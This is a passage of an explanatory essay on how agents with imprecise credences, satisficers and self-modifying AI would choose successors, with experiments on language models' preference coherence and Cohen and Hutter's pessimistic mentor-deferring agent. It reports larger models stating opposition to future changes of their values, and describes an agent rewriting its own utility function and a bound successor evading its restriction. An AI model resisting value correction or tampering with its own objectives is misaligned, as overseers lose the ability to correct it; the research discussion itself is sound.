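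This method has a computational advantage. Under suitable conditions on the utility function, a program can compute rising estimates that approach the true value, although it can't compute how close they are. In the example, the agent first assumes the worst about the silent program, so a later prediction from that program can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. If death counts as 0 and worse outcomes are possible, a late prediction might lower the estimate instead.

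The advantage is small, since AIXI still can't be computed exactly and researchers could already approximate it using a weaker kind of computability. Wyeth and Hutter also stress that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a well-motivated way to rescale the probabilities, which would make the agent precise again, but they know of no standard method.

Their results also make it harder to classify AIXI. When the lowest possible reward is zero, the Choquet integral gives the same values as AIXI's usual formula, because death and the worst possible future both add zero reward. The same behaviour then fits either a precise maximizer that might die or an imprecise agent that assumes the worst.

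## What successor would an agent with imprecise credences build?

An agent that can rewrite itself chooses its successor using its current beliefs and decision rule. If only the successor's choices matter, a precise expected-utility maximizer expects a copy of itself to do at least as well as anything else it could build. An agent with imprecise credences may expect a copy to do worse than some alternative, such as a precise agent or a copy that can't abandon the plan its maker gave it.

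### Choosing a successor for one bet

A fair coin is tossed, and a Gamma-maximin agent's credence in an unrelated claim *p* ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent's successor will learn whether *p* has the same truth value as "the coin landed heads", and can then pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. This is the painted coin example again, except that the successor can't refuse this information.

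Every member of the credal set assigns a match a probability of 0.5. For a member with credence *x* in *p*, a successor that buys only after a match has an expected value of 0.5(*x* − 0.4), and one that buys only after a mismatch has an expected value of 0.5(0.6 − *x*). A successor that buys in both cases has an expected value of 0.1, the sum of these, whatever *x* is.

When an ordinary copy updates on the news, its credence in heads dilates to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. It declines the ticket whatever the news is, so building it is worth 0. Building a copy committed to buying in both cases is worth 0.1, as is building a precise agent with a credence of 0.5 in *p*, which will buy after any news. But a precise agent with a credence of 0.9 in *p* will buy only after a match, so building it is worth −0.15 when evaluated with a credence of 0.1 in *p*.

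The agent therefore prefers one precise successor to an ordinary copy of itself, as Omohundro predicted. But it likes the bound copy just as much as that successor, and it prefers an ordinary copy to the precise agent with a credence of 0.9. No successor can guarantee more than 0.1, because buying after each piece of news has an expected value of only 0.05 by the 0.5 credence in the agent's set.

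Now suppose the successor's only decision will be whether to pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if *p* is true. The precise agent with a credence of 0.5 will buy the ticket, and that purchase might be worth −0.3. An ordinary copy will decline. The table gives the worst-case value of each successor for these two decisions, and for a case where the agent thinks each decision is exactly 50% likely.

| Successor | Heads ticket, after the news | Ticket on *p* | Each equally likely |
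|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy bound to the best plan | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Precise, credence 0.3 in *p* | −0.15 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Precise, credence 0.5 in *p* | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Precise, credence 0.9 in *p* | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.225 |

The agent wants its successor to carry out its plan, and a precise credence helps only if it produces the choices in that plan. To match the best plan for both decisions, the credence would have to be exactly 0.4, and the successor would have to break ties by buying the heads ticket and declining the ticket on *p*. In general, the plan with the best worst case may be the one a Bayesian with a suitable prior would choose. But this prior depends on which decisions lie ahead, so the agent can't find it by studying the evidence about *p*.

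The agent could build a copy of itself and bind it to a plan containing the same choices a precise successor would make. A precise successor can therefore beat the best bound copy only if it needs fewer resources to build and run, or if it handles decisions that the plan left out.

### Which decision rules recommend themselves?

Agents rarely know exactly which decisions they will face, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses this uncertainty to test decision rules. He thinks money pumps prove little, because a rule that does badly in one contrived sequence of choices might make up for it elsewhere. Weighing good performance in some situations against bad performance in others itself requires a decision rule, so he evaluates each rule by its own standards. A rule is self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among decision rules is permitted to choose that same rule, and self-undermining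 if not. Philosophers use this choice to test theories, but a self-modifying agent would actually have to make it.

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) imagines an agent that will face a decision with two options and two possible states of the world. The four utilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, independently of the true state. The agent's credence in the first state is a range. If its decision rule permits both options, an independent tie-breaker picks one. Pettigrew compares each rule with midpoint expected utility, which maximizes expected utility using the middle of the range.

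When the range runs from 0 to 1, we can calculate the results exactly, and they are the same under every member of the credal set.

| How the successor chooses | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Midpoint expected utility | 0.617 |
| Gamma-maximin | 0.600 |
| E-admissibility or maximality, with arbitrary tie-breaking | 0.583 |
| At random | 0.500 |

Gamma-maximin does worse than the midpoint rule because it is too cautious across the whole set of possible decisions. An agent using it prefers a sure 0.4 to an option worth 0.3 in the first state and 1 in the second. The agent might lose nothing by this in that one decision, but it is equally likely to face the mirror image, where the risky option is worth 1 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. Whichever state is true, an agent that took the risky option both times would gain 0.6 over the sure option in one decision and lose 0.1 in the other.

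Pettigrew's verdicts for other ranges are similar:

- Midpoint expected utility always recommends itself. It picks the option with the highest expected utility in every decision, so by its own credence no other rule can do better on average.
- Gamma-maximin undermines itself for every range he tested that starts at 0, and for the range from 0.1 to 0.3. The worst-case value of using the midpoint rule is higher than that of using Gamma-maximin.
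- For E-admissibility and maximality, which agree here, every member expects the midpoint rule to do better in the ranges he plotted, which start at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

With three options and a range from 0.3 to 0.6, maximality even recommends E-admissibility over itself, and both recommend the midpoint rule over themselves.

The verdict on E-admissibility and maximality depends on the agent breaking ties arbitrarily. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) revises it by letting the agent choose a picking strategy, which specifies one option for every decision it might face, like instructions left for a stockbroker. A strategy that always maximizes expected utility under the same member of the credal set follows E-admissibility, and the rule permits the agent to adopt it, so E-admissibility doesn't forbid every way of following it. But it does forbid any strategy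 that isn't almost certain to maximize expected utility under a single probability function. Maximality does the same if the agent has precise credences about a broad enough range of possible decisions. Gamma-maximin still undermines itself outright under some kinds of uncertainty about the decision ahead.

The heads ticket shows why arbitrary tie-breaking fails. After either piece of news, E-admissibility permits both buying and declining. A successor that tosses another fair coin to decide has an expected value of 0.05 under every member of the credal set, while one that always buys has 0.1. Both E-admissibility and maximality therefore forbid building the coin-tosser. Both rules permit precise successors with credences of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, but they also permit a copy that keeps the whole credal set and always uses the same member to choose.

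This is the best support so far for Omohundro's prediction about behaviour, since an agent that follows either rule would have its own reason to make its successor act like a precise maximizer. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how E-admissibility, used this way, differs from a version of expected utility theory that permits several different precise credences. The credal set can stay in the program and guide decisions the strategy didn't cover, which is a difference that matters for self-modification.

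The result also relies on the agent having precise credences about which decisions it will face. An agent that can't put a number on *p* may also be unable to assign precise probabilities to its future decisions. If a Gamma-maximin agent knew nothing about them, the worst case would be a decision in which every option is worth 0 in the true state, so every successor would score 0. Pettigrew uses the same reasoning to show that maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome and needs no probabilities, recommends itself. But he adds that a rule can easily pass this test by ruling out very little. The Gamma-maximin agent would be reflectively consistent because it permits a copy of itself, but it also permits every other successor, so it wouldn't be reflectively stable.

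### Satisficers that build maximizers

A similar problem affects satisficers, which settle for any action that clears a threshold. Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer that can meet its target may also do so by turning itself into a maximizer, since the maximizer's expected utility will be at least as high unless other agents punish it for being one. For a program that can edit itself, this may be the easiest way to meet the target.

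One of Armstrong's readers described a game show in which a satisficer *has* to change. The satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its expected total is 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 to get 10, so its expected total would be 9. A satisficer can therefore fail to be even reflectively consistent, although Arbital uses satisficers as an example of reflectively consistent agents.

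An E-admissible agent that breaks ties by tossing a coin is in the same position as the satisficer. Each of its later choices is permissible when it makes it, but its present rule forbids it to be an agent that chooses this way. Both agents have to settle in advance what they will do when their rule permits several options. Maximizing is an obvious way for the satisficer to do this, because more utility is never worse by its standards. The E-admissible agent could maximize expected utility under any of the many probability functions in its credal set, and its rule doesn't favour any of them.

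Armstrong also found agents that don't turn into maximizers. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, he considers an agent that maximizes *f*(*E*(*U*)), where *E*(*U*) is its expected utility and the function *f* rises in some places and falls in others. For example, the agent might care only that its expected utility lies between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent will choose between the other two.

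The agent can fix its choices for the three pairs in eight ways. Two are circular, such as choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These give an expected utility of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is what the agent wants. The other six correspond to consistent rankings. Each differs from a circular policy in one choice, which moves the expected utility by at least 5/3 and takes it outside the range. If this agent had to fix its choices in advance, it would therefore make them circular.

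The agent doesn't have to modify itself in this case, because it can wait and pick 5 if it is available, and otherwise choose at random between 0 and 10. But if the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent would want to modify itself before chance removed one, because if 11 were removed, it couldn't get into its range by choosing between 0 and 4. Armstrong called the design highly unstable. It is a counterexample to the idea that an unstable agent must turn into an expected-utility maximizer, though an artificial one, since few designers would want an agent that avoids high expected utility for its own sake.

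Armstrong also noted that information can never hurt an agent that can modify itself before receiving it, since the agent can program itself to ignore the information. The Gamma-maximin agent that would pay not to see the painted coin therefore has no reason to pay if it can first program its successor to ignore the coin.

### Choosing a whole policy in advance

In 2014 the AI researcher Nate Soares wrote a series of posts about agents that maximize their minimum expected utility, a rule also called Gamma-maximin. In one of his examples, two tennis players are about to play each other, and one of them would win 99 times out of 100, but the agent doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers odds of two to one on either player. The agent refuses to bet on either, because the player it backs might have only a 1% chance of winning, an expected loss of 97 cents for every dollar bet.

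Soares showed that two unusual kinds of Bayesian would make the same choices as an ambiguity-averse agent. One believes that nature will settle every ambiguous fact against it after it chooses. The other believes that a version of itself exists for each possibility, and cares only about the version with the worst odds. He concluded that ambiguity aversion can be consistent, but that people have no good reason to share either outlook.

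An agent that can bind its successor, though, can have it toss a fair coin to decide which player to back in the bookmaker's bet. The bet then has a 50% chance of winning, whichever player is better, so it is worth 50 cents per dollar of payout. A Gamma-maximin agent therefore wants a successor that is bound to toss the coin and bet, because an ordinary copy would back out once the coin had picked a player.

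A reader of the posts made this objection with a different bet. A coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One ticket pays $1.10 on heads, another pays $1.10 on tails, and each costs 50 cents. A second coin, which is fair, determines which ticket the agent will be offered. Agreeing in advance to buy either ticket has an expected profit of 5 cents, whatever the first coin's bias. Once the fair coin has landed, the offered ticket could have an expected loss of 6 cents, so the agent refuses it. The agent would therefore prefer not to see how the fair coin lands, or would modify itself to accept either ticket.

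This reversal violates independence because the agent would rather decline each ticket than buy it, but would rather take an even chance of buying one or the other than decline both. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any such violation can make a rule undermine itself. They compare such a rule to the philosopher David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that rates a rival magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable.

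Another reader answered the objection by saying that the problem lay in how the agent updates, and that an agent could apply minimum expected utility to whole policies instead. AI researchers call a design updateless if it chooses a policy using its starting beliefs, which builds in the commitment from the beginning. The first reader thought this would leave no ambiguity aversion, and the agent would act just like an ordinary Bayesian. The second answered that the agent would still refuse a ticket if it could work out that it would only ever be offered one.

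Applying the idea to Ellsberg's urn shows that each is right about some decisions. If the agent knows that it will only choose between red and black, its best policy is to choose red. But suppose a fair coin decides whether it faces that choice or the choice between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow. The ambiguity-averse policy, red and black-or-yellow, is worth 0.5 × 33.3 + 0.5 × 66.7 = 50. The opposite policy, black and red-or-yellow, is also worth 50, because the probabilities of black and of red-or-yellow always add up to one. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two policies. So an updateless agent stays averse to ambiguity where it can't count on opposite risks cancelling out.

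A copy that is bound to the plan but still judges its options by its updated credal set would want to abandon the plan after hearing the news, and it might find a way round the restriction, like Omohundro's agent with a revulsion against editing its own code. A precise successor with a credence of 0.5 in *p* would not want to abandon the plan, which is an advantage. An updateless successor has the same advantage, because it keeps judging policies by the credal set it started with. As with the money pumps, the problem doesn't arise for an agent that uses E-admissibility.

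However, when the successor chooses whole plans, what it may do now can depend on what it would have done in other circumstances. Under E-admissibility, it may decline the heads ticket after a match only if it would have bought after a mismatch, because declining both times has lower expected utility than buying both times under every member of the credal set. In *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, Huntley and Troffaes (2009) prove that an agent choosing whole plans can always ignore what it would have done in other circumstances only if its rule ranks all options from best to worst. E-admissibility and maximality don't provide such a ranking. Gamma-maximin does, but the coin case shows that a ranking isn't enough. The successor must therefore remember its maker's plan or reconstruct it from the original credal set.

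### When does self-modification leave an agent's choices unchanged?

A precise agent doesn't disagree with its later self in this way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove this for agents whose actions can also change the policy or the utility function they will use next. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

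- If it judges future events by whatever utility function it will have by then, its best move is to adopt one that is always satisfied. A chess program that discovered a bug allowing it to edit its utility function would do this and no longer care about winning.
- If it uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, it is indifferent to modifications and might damage itself by accident.
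- If it uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will choose, it only makes modifications that are harmless by its original standards.

The third result applies only to situations the agent reaches. A modified policy might choose badly in other situations, but this never affects what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent optimizes perfectly, and self-modification can be harmful when it doesn't.

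A careful Gamma-maximin agent can meet both conditions in the third case, but it will prefer to change itself. The proof requires a single probability function, which makes the value of a policy the average of its values after each possible observation, weighted by the probabilities of those observations. A policy that is best at the start must therefore still be best after every observation the agent thought possible. Worst-case values don't average in this way, because the worst case can come from a different member of the set after each observation. After a match, the heads ticket has its lowest expected value under the member with a credence of 0.1 in *p*, and after a mismatch, under the member with a credence of 0.9. No member gives the ticket a low expected value after both observations, but an ordinary copy of the agent would decline it after either one.

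So a Gamma-maximin agent that judges by its present standards and correctly predicts its successor's choices has a reason to modify itself, because the change is an improvement by those standards, from 0 to 0.1 in the coin case. The theorem explains why an agent that is already precise would keep its way of choosing, but it doesn't give an imprecise agent a reason to become precise.

### Successors that pay for the wrong things

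Bales warns that a successor with repaired preferences may pay for the wrong things. For example, an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has to remove at least one of these preferences to make its successor's preferences transitive. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

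The same can happen when an agent replaces its imprecise credences with precise ones. Suppose a Gamma-maximin agent builds a successor that gives each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of 1/3. If the successor holds a ticket on red, it will swap it for a ticket on black and a cent. Its maker values the red ticket at 33.3 and the black one at 0, so it would pay a good deal to prevent the swap if that were the only decision ahead. Other precise credences would only lead to different disagreements, since none of them reproduces all of the maker's choices at the urn.

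Bales's point has less force against an agent that uses E-admissibility or maximality. Such an agent would not object if its precise successor paid 0.4 for a ticket on *p*, but it would not object to a successor that declined the ticket either.

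## Do language models become more like expected-utility maximizers?

Researchers can test part of Omohundro's prediction by giving weak and strong language models the same choices and checking whether the strong ones choose more coherently. Any trend would be evidence about the effects of selection by developers, but it would not show what a model would do if it could redesign itself.

### Forced choices between outcomes

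In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time and to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, because the order can affect a model's choice.

They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. To allow for inconsistent answers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average utilities $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ and variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the model should choose *x* with probability

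$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Utilities of this kind predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also answered more decisively, and in the largest ones the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices across three pairs are circular.

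Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Larger models assigned lotteries utilities closer to the expected utility of the prizes. The trend also held when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of a future election.

These results are less informative about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but their prompt allowed only two answers, so a model with a preferential gap between two options would look decisive if it always picked the same one. Decisiveness isn't a sign of precise credences either, since a Gamma-maximin agent can rank every pair of options despite having imprecise credences.

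### What happens when one option improves?

We can tell a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a similar test. For each of 100 of the earlier statements, they wrote seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model with a consistent ranking should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same fixed statement.

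On average, the models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, even though they recognized the better of two versions of the same statement 97.3% of the time. The table gives the pass rates for six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
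| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. That is true of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, in which the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The middle model did best both with and without reasoning. But reasoning made little difference to two of the other models and made GLM-4.5 worse.

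The pass rate is also a crude measure. A single small dip counts as a failure, even though steadily rising curves fitted the results well overall. A model can also pass by rejecting all seven versions every time. Claude Opus 4.6's choices barely changed along the ladders, which may partly explain its high score.

Ajayi and colleagues call the failures intransitivity, but they could also come from preferential gaps. A model that can't rank a comparison statement against either of two versions may choose the worse version over the statement and then the statement over the better version.

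### Choices with consequences for the model

In the experiments described so far, the models only stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. For one set of tasks, each model saw 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions, mostly from Quora. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

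Some of this trend comes from position bias. If a model usually picks the first option and the researchers randomize the order, its choices will contain many cycles. Six models were strongly biased, choosing one position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive questions. Without them, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, a value that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of tasks, taken from professional work, the correlation without the strongly biased models was only −0.25.

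Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That makes sense if the concern is exploitation, since a trader who controls the order of the offers could profit from position bias. But the trend across all 20 is weaker evidence that capable models have something like a utility function, because part of it may only show that they are less affected by the order of the options.

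Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. The utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the model's higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

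The models could have written better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences, since their entries got worse when winning would fund something harmful. An expected-utility maximizer that wanted the higher-ranked outcome would have written the better entry without any urging, unless it doubted that the sponsor would pay. It is therefore risky to infer what a model will pursue elsewhere from its forced choices. In an earlier test by Mazeika and colleagues, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely, though these were still stated choices.

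### Can averaging create a ranking?

Combining a model's answers to differently worded questions can make its preferences look more orderly than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations involved seven principles, including loyalty and fairness. Each model made 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation, for a total of 60 sets.

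In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer to every pair. The model gave that answer at least 90% probability for every pair in only 8 of those sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

A model might also draw on several rankings, using one of them for each answer. This would limit its answers. Suppose a model judges X worse than Y 90% of the time, and Y worse than Z 90% of the time. Then it must use rankings that place X worse than Y and Y worse than Z at least 80% of the time, so it should judge X worse than Z at least that often. If it does so only 60% of the time, no mixture of rankings fits, although a single ranking still matches its majority answers. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture.

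Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have one consistent ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

This is a reason to be cautious about Mazeika and colleagues' results, since they also averaged over the order of the options. The comparison isn't exact, because Wasson and colleagues also averaged over violations of different severity and tested the models without reasoning.

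Models choose more consistently when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return. After correction for position bias, 85.7% to 100% of each model's scorable triples were transitive. Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees. Under the fitted utilities, Qwen 3 8B would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with 5% and 10%, while Ministral 3 8B would choose the safer one.

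But adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed the models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. An expected-utility maximizer would ignore the third portfolio. According to Buchanan and Foster, adding it mostly affects how strongly a model prefers one portfolio to the other, so it changes the choice only when the two are nearly equal in value. They also report almost perfect "completeness" for most models, but this means only that the models almost always answered with one of the letters offered.

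### Bets with unknown odds

Tests of transitivity reveal little about whether a model has precise credences. Ellsberg's urn problem is more relevant. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested a version of it on small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The model chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mixture, and won money if the ball drawn was red. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. One Olmo model seemed neutral because its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

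Reasoning brought the models closer to the four axioms but didn't remove their preference for the known urn. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B came close to maximizing expected money when it knew the odds, yet it still strongly preferred that urn. A Gamma-maximin agent would make the same choices. The axiom scores are somewhat weaker evidence, though, because the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize monetary gain.

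The urn test can't establish that the models have imprecise credences, because the models could bet only on red. A model with a precise credence of 0.4 in drawing red from the unknown urn would also choose the known one. To rule this out, the researchers would have to offer the same choice with a prize for black. No single probability function would explain a strict preference for the known urn in both cases. Even then, the models might just be repeating what people usually choose, since their training data probably contains many discussions of Ellsberg's urn and of people's usual choices.

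In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions on which most people depart from the standard theory. On the six questions about preferences, including one based on Ellsberg's work, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers and so fitted expected utility less well. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Imitation of people may also explain this trend. On the ten questions about beliefs, newer and larger models gave less human-like and more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

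Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. If so, outside selection could improve a model's probabilities while moving its choices away from expected utility. This fits the point that log loss rewards accurate predictions without determining how a system should act on them. But the evidence comes from only six questions, and the models are several generations old.

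In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) proposes measuring how closely an agent follows expected utility. In his statistical model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\alpha EU}$, where *EU* is the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. When $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. If one of two options is better by 0.05, an agent with an $\alpha$ of 110 chooses it 99.6% of the time, and an agent with an $\alpha$ of 52 chooses it 93% of the time.

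Helzner found roughly those values for GPT-4o on gambles modelled on Ellsberg's urn, at the lowest and highest settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He found no clear trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As Helzner points out, the method can't detect ambiguity aversion because it assumes that the agent has a single probability function. If a model avoided an urn because its contents were unknown, the method could instead estimate that the model assigns a low probability to winning. The method also reveals little about a model's beliefs, because different combinations of probabilities and utilities can explain its choices about equally well.

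### Do capable models act on a single probability?

Two recent studies come closer to testing for precise credences. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether each of seven models states probabilities that are consistent with one another. In one type of problem, a model sees a news source's track record and has to judge a claim the source has reported. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to the claim being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless, its probability for the claim should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit the others.

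The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning didn't go with greater coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning averaged about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while the less coherent Grok 4.7 used about 7,200.

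In every model, the less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate, so training for accuracy may also make models more coherent. But Potash's prompt required a single probability, just as a forced choice requires the model to pick an option. An agent with a credal set (a set of probability functions rather than just one) would also pass this test if it always reported probabilities from the same function in the set.

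Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied models' decisions as well as their stated probabilities. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they asked 16 questions, which called for either a probability or a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Many of the decisions came in equivalent forms. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

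Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about a case to infer one number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and predicted the other answers from it. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, and they also worked for forms of the question that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their statistical model. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

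This is the best evidence so far that capable models act as if they had precise credences. If a model's range of credences varied in width from case to case, and the model chose cautiously when the range was wide, a second number should have improved the predictions. A cautious model whose range had about the same width in every case would be harder to detect, because its caution would look like a stricter threshold for acting. The decisions also didn't include choices between known and unknown odds, where precise and imprecise agents differ most.

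### Would a model want to change how it decides?

None of these experiments let a model redesign itself or choose a successor, and none put a model through a sequence of trades like those in a money pump. Wang and colleagues let models act for up to ten turns with web search and other tools, but only to see how they would use free time.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to asking about self-modification. They added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would reverse in the future, and found that larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. This suggests that larger models would rather keep their present values, as Omohundro expected, but it doesn't show whether they would replace a credal set with a single probability function. The models also only stated these preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show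 that current models resist changes to their values.

Developers can train a model to come closer to expected-utility maximization in a particular area, whether or not the model would have chosen the change. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function for portfolios, once with almost no risk aversion and once with a stronger aversion. Its choices closely matched both targets.

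## How does an agent that defers when its models disagree work?

Language models get their ways of choosing from training, but theorists have also designed cautious agents and proved what they will do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized "pessimistic" agent that prepares for the worst case among its most probable models of the world. It sometimes defers to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that developers already trust. The design is meant to address the problem that a capable agent might fail in ways nobody has thought to forbid.

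### Acting on the worst plausible model

The agent has a list of world-models, which may be infinite. Each model gives the probability of every observation and reward that could follow the agent's next action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β. It then chooses the policy

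$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has selected, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted future reward of policy π under model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent therefore applies Gamma-maximin to its most probable models.

Suppose there are three models with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent can take either a new action or a familiar one.

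| Action | Model 1 (0.6) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.1) | Expected value | Worst case, β = 0.85 | Worst case, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An expected-value maximizer takes the new action. The pessimistic agent also takes it when β is 0.85, because the first two models have a combined weight of 0.9 and it ignores the third. When β is 0.95, it has to include the third model, so it takes the familiar action.

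### When the agent asks for help

An agent this cautious might never learn that the new action is safe. The mentor solves this problem by sometimes acting on the agent's behalf. The agent also assigns probabilities to the policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their current probabilities and calculates how much reward that policy would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

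In the example with β at 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent draws the first model 60% of the time and then defers if the random amount is below 0.4, which has a 20% chance of happening. It draws the second model 30% of the time and then has a 15% chance of deferring. If it draws the third, it doesn't defer. Its overall chance of deferring is therefore 16.5%.

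If the mentor takes the new action and earns any reward, the agent can rule out the third model, which predicted none. The worst case for the new action is then 0.8, and the agent will take it without help. But if the third model is right, the mentor causes the damage by taking the action. The agent therefore relies on the mentor to avoid disasters, though the mentor doesn't have to recognize a disaster in someone else's plan.

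### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the pessimistic policy eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor's policy would, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, and that actual rewards always stay above some small positive number, even though the agent considers a reward of zero possible.

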